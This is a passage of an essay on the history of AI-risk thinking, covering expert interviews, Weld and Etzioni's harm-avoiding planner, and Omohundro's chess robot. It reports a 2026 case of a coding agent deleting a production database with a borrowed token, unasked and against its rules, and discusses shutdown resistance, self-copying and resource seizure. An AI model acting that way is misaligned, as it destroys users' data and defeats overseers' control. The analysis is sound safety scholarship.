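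Gács doubted that events would ever settle the question about human-level AI as Kruel had worded it, because he thought people develop machines to enhance and complement their own abilities, not to compete with them directly. He expected that whenever a machine took over a task, people would dismiss the task as unworthy of humans, so that nobody would ever have to admit defeat. But he was much less comfortable than Hayes about where this would lead. "Day for day, we are yielding decision power to smart machines," he wrote, because doing so brings a competitive advantage.

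To illustrate this, Gács offered a parable he had thought up almost forty years before. The United States and the Soviet Union go to war, and each consults its computer. The American computer advises dropping the first bomb on the Pentagon, and the Soviet computer advises dropping it on the Kremlin. The Americans have enough common sense left to ignore the advice. The Soviets are more disciplined and obey, and they win because both computers were right. From then on the computers rule. Gács never says how intelligent they are, and the story doesn't depend on it.

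### A machine has no ambition unless someone builds it in

Kruel asked Hayes whether researchers should work out how to make AI friendly before building it. Hayes replied that a manufactured system has no reason to have any emotional attitude to people, friendly or unfriendly. It would not lust for power unless somebody tried to make it do so, and as far as he knew nobody was trying. He asked Kruel to picture "an unworldly boffin who just wants to be left alone to think". It would answer people's questions but have neither the wish nor the means to change the world. Hayes saw no danger at all in such a device, however intelligent.

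Other respondents held similar views of machines. Uther said that his colleagues were working on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation". He argued that a human assistant has his own goals and needs persuading, whereas an AI would put all its intelligence into its owner's goals "without argument". Eray Özkural, a computer scientist, thought that a machine for solving scientific problems needed no body and did not have to be an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. He advised against building autonomous agents with selfish goals, which he considered very dangerous. Brooks returned to the subject some years later in Robohub's *artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*, arguing that a machine could be evil towards people only if it had both an intention to act and an understanding of human goals.

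I think this is the best of the four arguments, because Hayes identified what the films get wrong. A program does not develop resentment or a love of power just by getting better at reasoning, so it is a mistake to fear AI on the grounds that a clever machine is bound to hate us.

His critics on LessWrong replied that he had misunderstood "friendly". In the Singularity Institute's usage, a machine is unfriendly if its goals leave out human welfare, whether or not it feels anything about us. A construction firm that drains a marsh can kill the frogs without having anything against them. Hayes had argued only that machines would be indifferent to people, and an indifferent machine can still do harm.

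Hayes's description of the boffin also fits two different kinds of machine. The first runs a calculation on the hardware it has been given, prints the result and stops. The second treats getting the answer as a goal and takes whatever actions will achieve it, which might include acquiring more computers if the question is hard. Hayes wrote that his boffin had no desires, but also that it "just wants to be left alone", and a machine that wants this has some reason to stop people interrupting it. His reassurance holds for the first kind. Several readers defended him on that basis, and one imagined a greatly improved Watson with no tendency to modify itself or anything else. Others answered that the owner of such a machine could still ask it how to make a terrible weapon, so its safety would depend on who used it.

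The most practical exchange in these discussions concerned a street lamp. One reader imagined an AI with the narrow goal of keeping a street corner at constant brightness, and remarked that it might come to dislike the sun. Another, writing as an engineer, objected that no competent designer would specify the job like that. The designer would ask the lamp to maximise something like

F(light at the detector) − G(resources used).

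Here F is flat across the range of acceptable brightness, so the lamp gains nothing by perfecting its work, and it counts only the next five years. G rises more and more steeply, so the penalty for any grand scheme would exceed the reward. A critic suggested that the lamp might get round its budget by building a copy of itself without one. The engineer conceded that it is hard to define "resources directed towards this goal" in terms a machine can use, but thought that anyone able to build a machine that could plan such a trick would already have solved that problem. By this stage they were arguing about whether people can write down limits that will constrain a capable planner, and no longer about ambition.

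Some of the sceptics themselves described machines that kill by accident. Uther expected trouble that was less "Terminator" and more "Sorcerer's apprentice", the tale in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. He found this less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. Bentley saw no danger except from AI "so bad that it kills us by accident". Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh had often publicly debated Kevin Warwick, a British populariser of the robot threat. He answered Kruel by challenging the assumptions behind his questions. Bundy (2016) later argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that the real threat comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these endanger individuals but not humanity.

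That is a sensible description of most accidents with machines. But once Bundy and Bentley accept that a machine can kill by mistake, they can't rely on its lack of malice, and their case depends on the accidents staying small. A very capable machine that has misunderstood its instructions, like the broom, might get much further than a stupid one, which usually fails early.

### Worry can wait

David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina told Kruel that he had long asked himself such questions and was surprised that others were not more concerned, but he also wrote that "right now the problems with AI seem so difficult that I'm not worried". Levesque thought people worried little because the technology was well behind what earlier researchers had predicted. Bentley wished the field were on track to make something as clever as a frog. An anonymous respondent thought the field would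 stay stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein had a new idea, and would leave speculation to science-fiction writers until then.

Anyone who had watched AI since the 1970s had good reason to think the danger imaginary or remote. The people predicting rapid change mostly pointed to faster computers, and critics disputed that inference. In the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006, Drew McDermott, who had imagined the AI winter in 1984, criticised Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI. In *Singular Simplicity*, an article in the *IEEE Spectrum* report, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) traced the story of the singularity, which the subtitle called "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong", to the habit of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* lists Gordon Moore among the doubters, although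 the trend that believers cited most was his own observation about the growing number of components on a chip.

Still, refuting Kurzweil shows only that one argument for the conclusion is bad. AI might arrive on a different schedule, for reasons that neither he nor his critics had considered.

To conclude that precautions can wait because the machines are far off, a person needs some idea of how far off they are and how long the precautions will take. Plaisted said he had no idea how long human-level AI might take, and Levesque said much the same. The anonymous respondent's picture of a field stuck until a genius turns up weakens the argument more than ignorance does, because nobody can predict when that will happen and there may be little notice. Cohen thought general reasoning was still "well beyond our grasp", but he was quite sure that a machine able to understand what it read would become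 "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. On that account, most of the time for preparation comes before the machine exists, when the danger still looks remote.

For the 20 Kruel respondents who gave full sets of dates, AI Impacts reports a median of 2035 for even odds of human-level AI. People willing to name dates may have been unusually optimistic, but many of those who dismissed the danger cannot have done so because they thought human-level AI was centuries away.

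Pei Wang, who was trying to build general AI himself, had a better reason for not insisting on safety first. He likened it to asking the Wright brothers to prove the aeroplane safe before they tried to build one. He argued that an AI's behaviour would depend on its experience as well as its design, so people would have to educate it to be friendly, and even then could not prove that it would be. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on machine ethics, compared the demand for proof to forbidding births until someone found a guarantee in a baby's DNA that it would never sin.

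Their objection to *proof* seems to me correct, and it counts somewhat against early safety work in general. In 2011 nobody knew what a general AI would look like, and a researcher could easily have spent a career on the safety of a design that was never built. But aircraft became safer because each crash left other people alive to study it and build better aircraft. The comparison works if early AI failures are similarly limited. Wang did not promise that they would be. He accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, said the same of physics, chemistry and biology, and concluded that people had no real alternative to going ahead with care.

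Someone can doubt the value of early safety work and still support some of it. Uther thought superintelligent machines were too distant to be urgent, but still called safety a worthwhile subject for a small number of researchers. Nilsson wanted roughly the same for the first few years.

### Safeguards and larger dangers

Plaisted was also reassured because he expected people to worry enough about the misuse of intelligent computers to take precautions. Uther said that building in an off switch is not hard. Monica Anderson, who ran a small AI company and put the chance of extinction at 0.00%, argued that every intelligence makes mistakes, and that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the latest model.

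Another of Kruel's respondents, Laurent Orseau, explained why a general AI might be difficult to unplug. It could copy itself, restore itself from backups and send emails in other people's names. It would be hard to jail or destroy, so it would have little to fear. Orseau nevertheless thought the risk of extinction would be fairly low, as long as people took it seriously.

That condition is also the weak point in Plaisted's forecast. He expected concern about the risk to lead to safeguards, but in the same interview he said that awareness of the risk was probably not as high as it should be. If researchers persuade the public and each other that there is nothing to fear, that concern may never develop. Kruel's interviews could themselves be used to reassure people. An Icelandic research institute announced the answers of John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson under the title *Experts' Answers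 to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, and told readers that, "fortunately", the experts believed AI's potential had limits.

Plaisted wanted some kind of ethical system built into robots, but thought engineers would have to understand them well enough to be sure the robots could not "get around it somehow". He did not say how engineers would reach that understanding.

Many respondents worried more about other threats. Rohrer named evolved viruses and bacteria, Nilsson feared terrorists with nuclear weapons, and Uther was alarmed by developments in biology. Levesque argued that the other threats to humanity were so much more probable that, if we survived all of them, "surviving the result of AI work would be comparatively easy".

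This ranking was defensible, since in 2011 nuclear weapons existed and general AI did not. But a ranking doesn't show how large the smaller risk is, and a smaller risk can still be worth guarding against. Surviving a pandemic also would not teach anyone how to control a machine. The respondents were not always comparing the same kind of harm, either. Hayes was most concerned about global warming, which he thought might end the present civilisation but did not expect to make humans extinct. It is reasonable to care more about a likely disaster than an unlikely extinction, but that is a judgement about what matters most, and AI researchers had no special authority on it.

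Cohen's estimate was low partly because he was pessimistic about people. He thought that if Americans kept rejecting science, they would destroy the research base that could produce intelligent machines, and then the planet. Someone who expects this could put the danger from AI near zero without having any view on what the machines would do if someone built them.

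## Researchers who wanted safety built in from the start

The LessWrong readers who argued about a street lamp wanted to know whether anyone could write down limits that a capable planner would have to respect. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, had tried to do this in 1994 for the planners of their day. *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* argued that researchers need a "credible and computationally tractable" way to make autonomous agents obey Asimov's First Law before releasing them into the real world.

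Etzioni was building "softbots", software robots that worked on Unix computers. He and Weld were worried about machines that do damage while carrying out ordinary orders. The paper doesn't discuss an intelligence explosion, and Etzioni later became a well-known sceptic about superintelligence.

### Orders that leave things out

In their first example, someone tells a construction robot to fill a pothole. It mends the road but leaves its steam roller, some chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the second, someone tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up to tape.

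Both machines reached their goals and did harm without any ill will. In each case, the harm was a side effect that the order did not mention and the person giving it would not have wanted. Someone who asks for a road to be mended, for example, would not think to add that the steam roller should leave afterwards.

Weld and Etzioni looked at several existing ways to prevent this. A designer could give the agent a utility function, a formula that scores every state of the world, but the agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. The agent could instead use a general logic of time to prove that each action was harmless, but that would also take far too long. Or an engineer could tune the agent's reactions by hand, but would have to do it again for every new goal and every user with a different idea of harm.

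They chose a more modest design, in which the agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. The rules come in two simple forms. The researchers admitted that such rules can express less than a utility function, and they did not claim to have found the right definition of harm. They wanted to show what kind of technical problem Asimov's law becomes when someone tries to program it.

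### Dont-disturb: make nothing worse

The stricter rule is called *dont-disturb*. It takes a condition, C, and forbids the agent to create any new violation of it. To protect files that have no backup, for example, a user could write:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and f stands for any file. The condition is that f either has a copy on tape or still exists on the disk.

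For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the world at the start, and let Wⱼ describe it after the agent's jth action. The symbol θ stands for a way of filling in the variables, such as putting a particular file in place of f, and ⊨ means that a description makes a statement true. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

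Whatever satisfied the condition at the start must still satisfy it after every action. The agent does not have to repair violations that existed before it acted. If the rule is to keep a user's files private and one of them is already public, the agent can leave it public.

Dont-disturb rules never conflict, because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. This makes them easier to combine than ordinary commands to keep something true, which can contradict one another. No general procedure can detect every such contradiction.

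Because everything is measured from the start, the rule above doesn't protect files created after the agent begins work. This lets the agent delete its own temporary files, but it could also delete a file that a colleague saved while it was working. Weld and Etzioni avoided that problem by assuming that nobody else changes anything during that time.

### Four responses to a threat

Their planner builds a plan one action at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb rule and works out the condition under which the effect would break the rule. For example, if a rule protects "P or Q" and an action makes P false, the action breaks the rule only if Q is also false, so the condition is "not Q".

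The comparison is cheap. Its running time grows with e × c, where e is the number of effects and c is the length of the rule in a standard logical form. If the planner finds a possible violation, it has to respond in one of four ways:

- **Disavow.** The effect was already true at the start, so the action changes nothing that matters and the planner can add it.
- **Confront.** The effect happens only under some condition, and the planner adds a step to make sure that the condition is false when the agent acts. Copying a file into a folder, for instance, destroys an older file only if the two have the same name, so the agent could rename one of them first.
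- **Evade.** The planner lets the effect happen but arranges matters so that the rule still holds afterwards.
- **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

In the disk example, the softbot considers the command *rm paper.tex*, which deletes the file paper.tex. The file exists and has no copy on tape. Deleting it makes the second half of the protected condition false, so the planner calculates that the command breaks the rule unless the file has a copy on tape, which would make the first half true.

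Disavowing fails because the file existed at the start, so its absence would be new. Confronting fails because *rm* deletes the file unconditionally, so the agent has no condition to prevent. Evading works because the planner can add a step that copies paper.tex to tape before deleting it from the disk, which frees the space and keeps the user's paper. The planner can also safely refuse to delete this file and look for another way to free space, perhaps by removing a file that already has a tape copy. If the only way to get below 90 percent is to destroy valuable files, the agent should turn down the request.

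The check may be quick, but its effect on the search for a plan is hard to predict. Ruling out dangerous actions can save time by leaving fewer possibilities to explore. But it can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe solution, possibly without ever stopping.

### Restore: clean up afterwards

Dont-disturb is too strict for many everyday purposes. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress some files, and the user will not mind as long as it compresses them again. For such cases Weld and Etzioni defined *restore*. A plan with goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ:

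if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Wₙ is the world after the last action, and ¬ means "not". Only the final state counts, and the agent is excused if the goal requires the condition to be false.

The priorities are therefore dont-disturb first, then the user's goal, then restore. An agent should disobey an order that it can't carry out safely, but it should obey one even if it can't clean up afterward.

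The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds goals for cleaning up whatever the plan has disturbed. It drops any clean-up goal it cannot achieve. This procedure is more lenient than the definition because the planner might choose a method that leaves a permanent mess when another safe method would have left none, and it does not go back to reconsider. Weld and Etzioni recognized this problem but said it had not occurred in the cases they had investigated. They thought tidying was usually easy because most actions in a kitchen or on a computer are reversible, partly because people have provided dishwashers and commands that undo other commands.

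Their own pothole example is hard for this scheme to handle. If a dont-disturb rule protects the clear road, the robot can never drive its steam roller onto the road to mend it. A restore rule would let the robot fill the hole even when it has no way of moving the roller afterwards. The public wants something in between, where the roller may block the road for an hour but the robot doesn't start unless it can finish the job and leave. The user could put this into the goal, but would have to remember to mention it, and the scheme was meant to solve the problem of users forgetting to mention things.

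### What they assumed and left open

All this works inside classical planning, which assumes that the agent's description of the world is complete and correct, that the agent is the only cause of change, and that each action happens in one indivisible step with effects the agent can predict completely. The designer must also list every effect of every action, because the planner does not work out indirect consequences.

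Weld and Etzioni assumed a static world and complete information, and they called relaxing those assumptions the most important of their open questions. They also asked how their work related to the older engineering field of software safety, and whether an agent could weigh one harm against another without the burden of full decision theory. Dont-disturb does not allow such tradeoffs, so it would forbid the agent to destroy one worthless file even to save a thousand valuable ones.

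They also asked a related question about resources. Anyone who makes an omelette has to break some eggs, they wrote, and "The question is, 'How many?'" They suggested a rule telling an agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but the agent might have to examine every possible plan to be sure of finding the one that used the least.

Weld and Etzioni had the most trouble with the second half of the First Law, which says that a robot must not allow harm through inaction. They proposed labeling each rule with whom the agent should enforce it on, which could be itself, a user called Sam, or everyone. But the agent has no information about what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy up while he is still working. They expected users to find this vigilance "extremely annoying". An agent that strictly followed this rule might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking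 for dangers to prevent.

The 1994 paper does not deal with an agent that tries to get round its own rules. The rule-checking is part of the planner, so the agent cannot act without it.

### Agents that face uncertainty or learn

Two replies each relaxed part of these assumptions. *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) dealt with actions whose results are uncertain. Milind Tambe later led the AAAI panel's group on disruptive advances. His own research group used a system of software assistants, Electric Elves, to reschedule meetings, choose presenters, track people's whereabouts and order meals. An assistant like this cannot predict with certainty whether its owner will be late, and it has to decide when to act and when to ask.

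In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe call this ability to hand decisions to people in key situations "adjustable autonomy". To plan for it, Pynadath and Tambe used a Markov decision process. The designer lists the possible situations and actions, the probability that each action leads to each situation, and a value for the results. An algorithm then calculates the action that does best on average in each situation.

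A policy that does best on average may still include an action the agent's owner would never accept, particularly if the designer got a number slightly wrong. So Pynadath and Tambe added four types of rule that forbid or require certain behaviour, and changed the standard algorithm to enforce them. They proved the new algorithm correct and reported results from a real deployment. Their agent can weigh drawbacks against one another, which dont-disturb cannot do, and still treat some rules as absolute. The guarantee depends on the designer having listed the right situations.

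The other reply, Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), dealt with agents that learn. Such an agent may change its behaviour after its designers have checked it, so the check may no longer apply. Gordon wrote the paper at the US Naval Research Laboratory as an explicit response to the call to arms. She thought the First Law too general to program directly and wanted to break it into testable rules such as "Never delete a user's file."

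Her agents follow plans written as finite-state machines, which are fixed sets of states with conditions for moving between them. A program called a model checker searches every state the plan can reach to see whether it ever breaks the rule. The agent then starts work and adjusts its plan as it learns. It checks the plan again after each adjustment, and if the check fails, it must try a different adjustment or repair the plan.

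A full recheck is slow because the number of states multiplies when agents work together. Gordon's test problems had three agents, and in the larger ones each agent had 45 states, which makes 45 × 45 × 45 = 91,125 combinations. A full recheck took about 48 minutes on average for one kind of rule, which requires every event of type p to be followed eventually by one of type q. An agent in the field can't wait that long each time it learns something.

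The simpler of Gordon's two solutions was to identify changes that need no recheck. If an agent only removes options from its plan, every sequence of actions it can still take was possible under the old plan. The earlier check showed that none of those sequences breaks the rule, so the smaller plan is also safe. Adding an option creates new sequences, so it requires a new check.

For those cases, Gordon wrote faster algorithms that examine only what has changed. On the larger problems, the fastest took about six millionths of a second, roughly half a billion times faster than the full recheck. It was fast partly because it allowed false alarms. It never passed an unsafe change, but half of its verdicts on these problems wrongly flagged a safe change as unsafe. She thought this acceptable, since the agent could try many other changes in the time a single full check would take.

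The tests used randomly generated plans, and her method did not handle chance or deadlines. It also needed a plan that a checker could search state by state. The neural networks that came to dominate AI a decade later have no such plan, and training them adjusts a huge number of weights at once, a very different kind of change from deleting an option from a list.

### Few answered the call

Gordon ended by saying that researchers still had to work out which rules best express Asimov's Laws. She wrote that Weld and Etzioni had made some first suggestions, "but much more remains to be done."

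Researchers did little work under that heading. Pynadath and Tambe's reply, written seven years after the call, listed twelve references, of which only two were research on the First Law, the 1994 paper and Gordon's. Gordon had found very little work on verifying systems that change, and the two closest examples concerned software that people edit, not agents that learn. There was a workshop on safe learning agents in 2002. In 2009, *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems* included Weld and Etzioni's paper (2009), fifteen years after it first appeared. The AAAI panel asked for more work on verification that same year.

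This evidence is thin and may understate the effort. Engineers worked on software safety without mentioning Asimov, and other researchers designed agents that obey "social laws", which restrict their actions in much the same way. But the subject stayed small for fifteen years, even though researchers had begun to make progress on it. Anyone who doubts the value of early safety work could point to Weld and Etzioni's algorithm, which is a kind of planner that is not central to AI today, but their description of the problem has lasted much better.

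### A deleted database in 2026

On 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*), a software agent did almost exactly what the softbot in the disk example does. It affected PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

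PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it also gave permission to delete volumes.

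The volume held both the live customer database and the backups, and a single command deleted everything in nine seconds. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

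Crane had an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers, but Railway did not dispute the central fact. Abdelwahab printed the same deletion command in a post on Railway's own blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Weld and Etzioni's analysis of side effects fits this case closely. The agent had a legitimate task, chose a destructive way of carrying it out, and destroyed data that had no separate backup. Suppose their planner had faced the same choice, with an accurate description of the delete command and a rule that every database must either exist or have a copy. It could not disavow the threat, because the database existed, or confront it, because the command deletes unconditionally. To evade the threat, it would need a copy that survived the deletion. The backups on the same volume would not count, since the command erases them too. The planner would therefore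 have to copy the data elsewhere first, or refuse and find another way to fix the credentials.

But the agent does not seem to have had an accurate description. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, though this one is consistent with what Crane found out about the token and the volume. If that guess led to the deletion, the assumption that failed was that the agent had complete and correct knowledge. Weld and Etzioni's planner would have failed in the same way if given a false statement that the command touched only test data. It would have found no conflict with the rule and added the deletion to its plan.

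The rules also had less force than those in Weld and Etzioni's 1994 planner, where an action had to pass a check before it could enter a plan. PocketOS's agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. A language model usually follows such instructions, but nothing forces it to. Crane concluded that they are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the systems the agent uses have to enforce the limits, by restricting access tokens to certain operations and preventing an agent from confirming deletions by itself.

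Some companies have moved in that direction. Prisma, which makes database tools, has programmed one of them to refuse the most destructive commands from an AI agent until a person consents. Railway recovered PocketOS's data within days, apparently in full, and then changed its system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, and the same delay now applies when a program sends the command. Weld and Etzioni thought this kind of reversible environment made agents easier to live with, and it works even when the agent is wrong about what it is deleting.

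In another reported accident, an agent was mistaken about what its action would do. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes that the post has since disappeared, so the evidence is weaker than for PocketOS. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained links to folders elsewhere. It treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them into the developer's live work and deleted what it found there. A rule protecting those files would not have helped a planner that mistook them for something else.

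Weld and Etzioni also predicted that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers find a credible way to make them safe. So far the prediction looks wrong. Companies have put agents to work without the kind of guarantee Weld and Etzioni wanted. Even after an accident as bad as this one, Crane demanded better safeguards rather than an end to coding agents. After Railway recovered his data, he said he had always loved its service and offered to help improve its tools.

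## Researchers who expected machines to surpass and displace people

Weld and Etzioni's agents were much less clever than the people who gave them orders. Other researchers considered what would happen once machines became cleverer than people, and some expected the machines to replace us. In the field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig came to treat this as a danger, whereas Hans Moravec looked forward to it.

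### A question at the end of the textbook

As a young professor at Berkeley, Russell read *Small World*, David Lodge's comic novel about literary academics. At a conference in the novel, a beginner asks a panel of famous theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. The question dismays them, because they have been too busy fighting each other to consider it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls thinking that someone could ask the leaders of AI a similar question. They wanted machines at least as intelligent as people, and gave little or no thought to what would happen if they got them.

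Russell and Norvig called the last section of their textbook's first edition, published in 1995, "What If We Do Succeed?" They pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion.

In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), Russell said that even in 1994 he could see there was an issue of control, because you only had to imagine being a gorilla and ask whether your ancestors should have produced humans. But he did not have a good understanding of why exactly people would fail to control their machines. The gorilla comparison did not explain this, because gorillas never designed humans, whereas engineers choose what a machine is for.

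In the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), the chapter *Philosophical Foundations* has a section on ethics and risks, where Russell and Norvig wrote that if AI was more likely to do harm than good, researchers would have a moral responsibility to redirect their work. They listed six risks: people might lose their jobs, have too much (or too little) leisure, lose their sense of being unique, or lose some of their privacy; it might become harder to hold anyone accountable; and "the success of AI might mean the end of the human race."

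They were not very worried about job losses, at least from existing programs. AI programs were approving credit card charges, which would have taken thousands of workers, but human labour would have cost too much for those jobs to exist.

The third edition came out around the start of 2010, within months of the AAAI panel's report. According to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), it now gave three and a half pages to the end of the human race and a paragraph or two to each of the other risks. Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system was any more dangerous than ordinary software, and described three ways it could go wrong. It might misread the situation, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack that kills billions. It might have the wrong goal. Or learning might change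 its behaviour in ways its designers never intended. They considered this last danger the most serious, and the only one unique to AI.

### The machine that minimises suffering

Their example of a wrong goal sounds kind. A designer tells a machine to minimise human suffering and scores it by adding up the suffering over time. If s₁ is the total suffering in the first year, s₂ the total in the second, and so on, the machine looks for the course of action that makes

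s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

as small as possible. Russell and Norvig remarked that people will find a way to suffer even in paradise, so every term is above zero as long as anyone is alive. If everyone dies in the first year, s₁ may be very large, but all the later terms are exactly zero. Suppose that killing everyone causes as much suffering as twenty ordinary years. From the twenty-first year onward the machine is ahead, and its lead keeps growing. By this measure the best plan is to end the human race as soon as possible.

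The designer's formula counts pain and leaves out everything else that people care about, including being alive. This is the same kind of mistake as forgetting to mention the steam roller. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides from a few years later, Russell gave the general rule that if a designer omits some elements of human values, the best policy often sets those elements to extreme values.

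A weak machine with this formula might do a lot of good. It would recommend painkillers and safer cars because it could not devise or carry out anything more drastic. The formula becomes deadly only in a machine with enough ability, so a trial with a weaker one might not reveal the fault.

Russell and Norvig also doubted that a designer could write the correct goal once and leave it alone. They argued that a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote from women. But a machine allowed to revise its own goals might notice that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insects have such primitive brains, and decide that it may kill people because their brains are primitive compared with its own. The two also reported Yudkowsky's advice that designers build in friendliness from the start but expect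 their design to be flawed. They offered no method for doing this, and concluded only that anyone who gives a program the ability to learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if the program only has to play chess.

### Omohundro's chess robot

The chess example came from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who gave a ten-minute version of his argument in Memphis in March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The roboticist Ron Arkin had spoken there about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could be harmful too. According to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

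Omohundro called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. His definition applied to any goal, and to systems built from either neural networks or logical rules. Suppose a robot's goal is to play good chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. More computers would improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. It also has a reason to copy itself, because the copies could play more games. If someone tries to add checkers to its goal, it has a reason to resist, because it would then play less chess.

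The reasoning about the off switch comes down to a small calculation. Say that the robot expects to play N more games if it stays on and none if it doesn't, that resisting has a probability q of working, and that the effort of resisting would cost it c games. It does better by resisting whenever

qN > c.

If N is in the millions, even a poor chance is worth taking. The robot does not need to fear death or dislike the person trying to unplug it. It seeks power because power is useful for chess, even though Pat Hayes may well have been right that a machine will not lust for power unless somebody makes it do so.

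The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The robot must have a goal that it could always achieve more fully with more time and equipment. An order to play one game and then stop would give it much less reason to resist being switched off. The robot must also know that it can be switched off, choose between actions by comparing their results, and have some practical way to resist. Finally, the designers must have put nothing into the goal that counts against resisting.

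Omohundro argued for one of these assumptions, that machines will choose consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting energy and never ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro told the audience that a theorem in economics shows an agent must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit its inconsistency. Competition and natural selection remove only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, but a machine able to rewrite its own program could look for all its weaknesses.

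Nobody can compute the utility-maximising move even in chess, let alone in the world, a problem Russell had worked on for years. Real machines will therefore fall short of Omohundro's ideal. This probably doesn't weaken the argument much, since even an imperfect reasoner can work out that a robot without power can't play chess.

A more serious problem is that the theorem places almost no limit on what an agent values. A machine could be consistent and still value obeying the person who can switch it off. Omohundro doubted that designers could restrain a machine by adding prohibitions. If they gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, he said, it would treat the revulsion as an obstacle and perhaps build a second program to do the work. That seems plausible when the prohibition conflicts with the machine's goal, but it is much less clear when obedience is the goal. Russell and Norvig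 had left open whether anyone can specify such a goal.

He admitted exceptions to the rule that a machine will protect its goal. A machine might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, or openly adopt a taste for revenge to deter rivals. Another exception was a machine whose goal is to have a different goal, though he thought people were unlikely to build one. In a later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he expected machines to keep copies of their data in different places and to defend themselves against intrusion and manipulation.

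*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), by the Responsible Intelligent Systems group at Utrecht University, makes a good objection to the idea of such drives. A chess program searches only through chess positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. However much computing power it has, the program cannot consider guarding its power cable, because that isn't a chess move.

The objection is true of Deep Blue, and Omohundro invited it by choosing chess as his example. But his robot acts in the physical world and can reason about being unplugged. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was already closer to that robot than to Deep Blue, because it could run commands on real computers. The objection therefore shows that the argument does not cover systems like Deep Blue. Experiments are needed to find out whether the systems it does cover behave as Omohundro expected, and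 in 2008 nobody had a suitable machine to test.

### A machine for the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky gave a similar example, in which the goal itself seems harmless. According to Russell and Norvig, he once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.

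In November 2026 a proof finally arrived, with the help of AI, and nobody's supercomputers went missing.

This does not refute Minsky, whose machine seizes resources because it can't finish the job with the computers it has. A system that can find the proof on the hardware its users have given it would gain nothing by taking more. A program that looks for a proof when someone asks also may not treat having the proof as a goal to pursue by any available means. It may work through the problem and stop, like the more reassuring kind of boffin in Hayes's reply. A test of Minsky's argument would need a system that pursued a result by any available means, couldn't get it with the resources it had, and was able to take more.

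The proof's quiet arrival doesn't show whether Minsky's argument was right, because people who accepted the argument and people who thought it silly would both have expected the proof to arrive quietly. It is evidence against the view that a machine able to settle the hypothesis was bound to be dangerous, but Minsky had said only that such a machine might be.

### Machines as heirs

Minsky did not dread every future in which machines take over. In his 1994 *Scientific American* essay "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", he answered that they would, but that they would be our children. He expected people to replace worn-out parts of their bodies, and eventually parts of their brains, until there was no clear line between person and machine.

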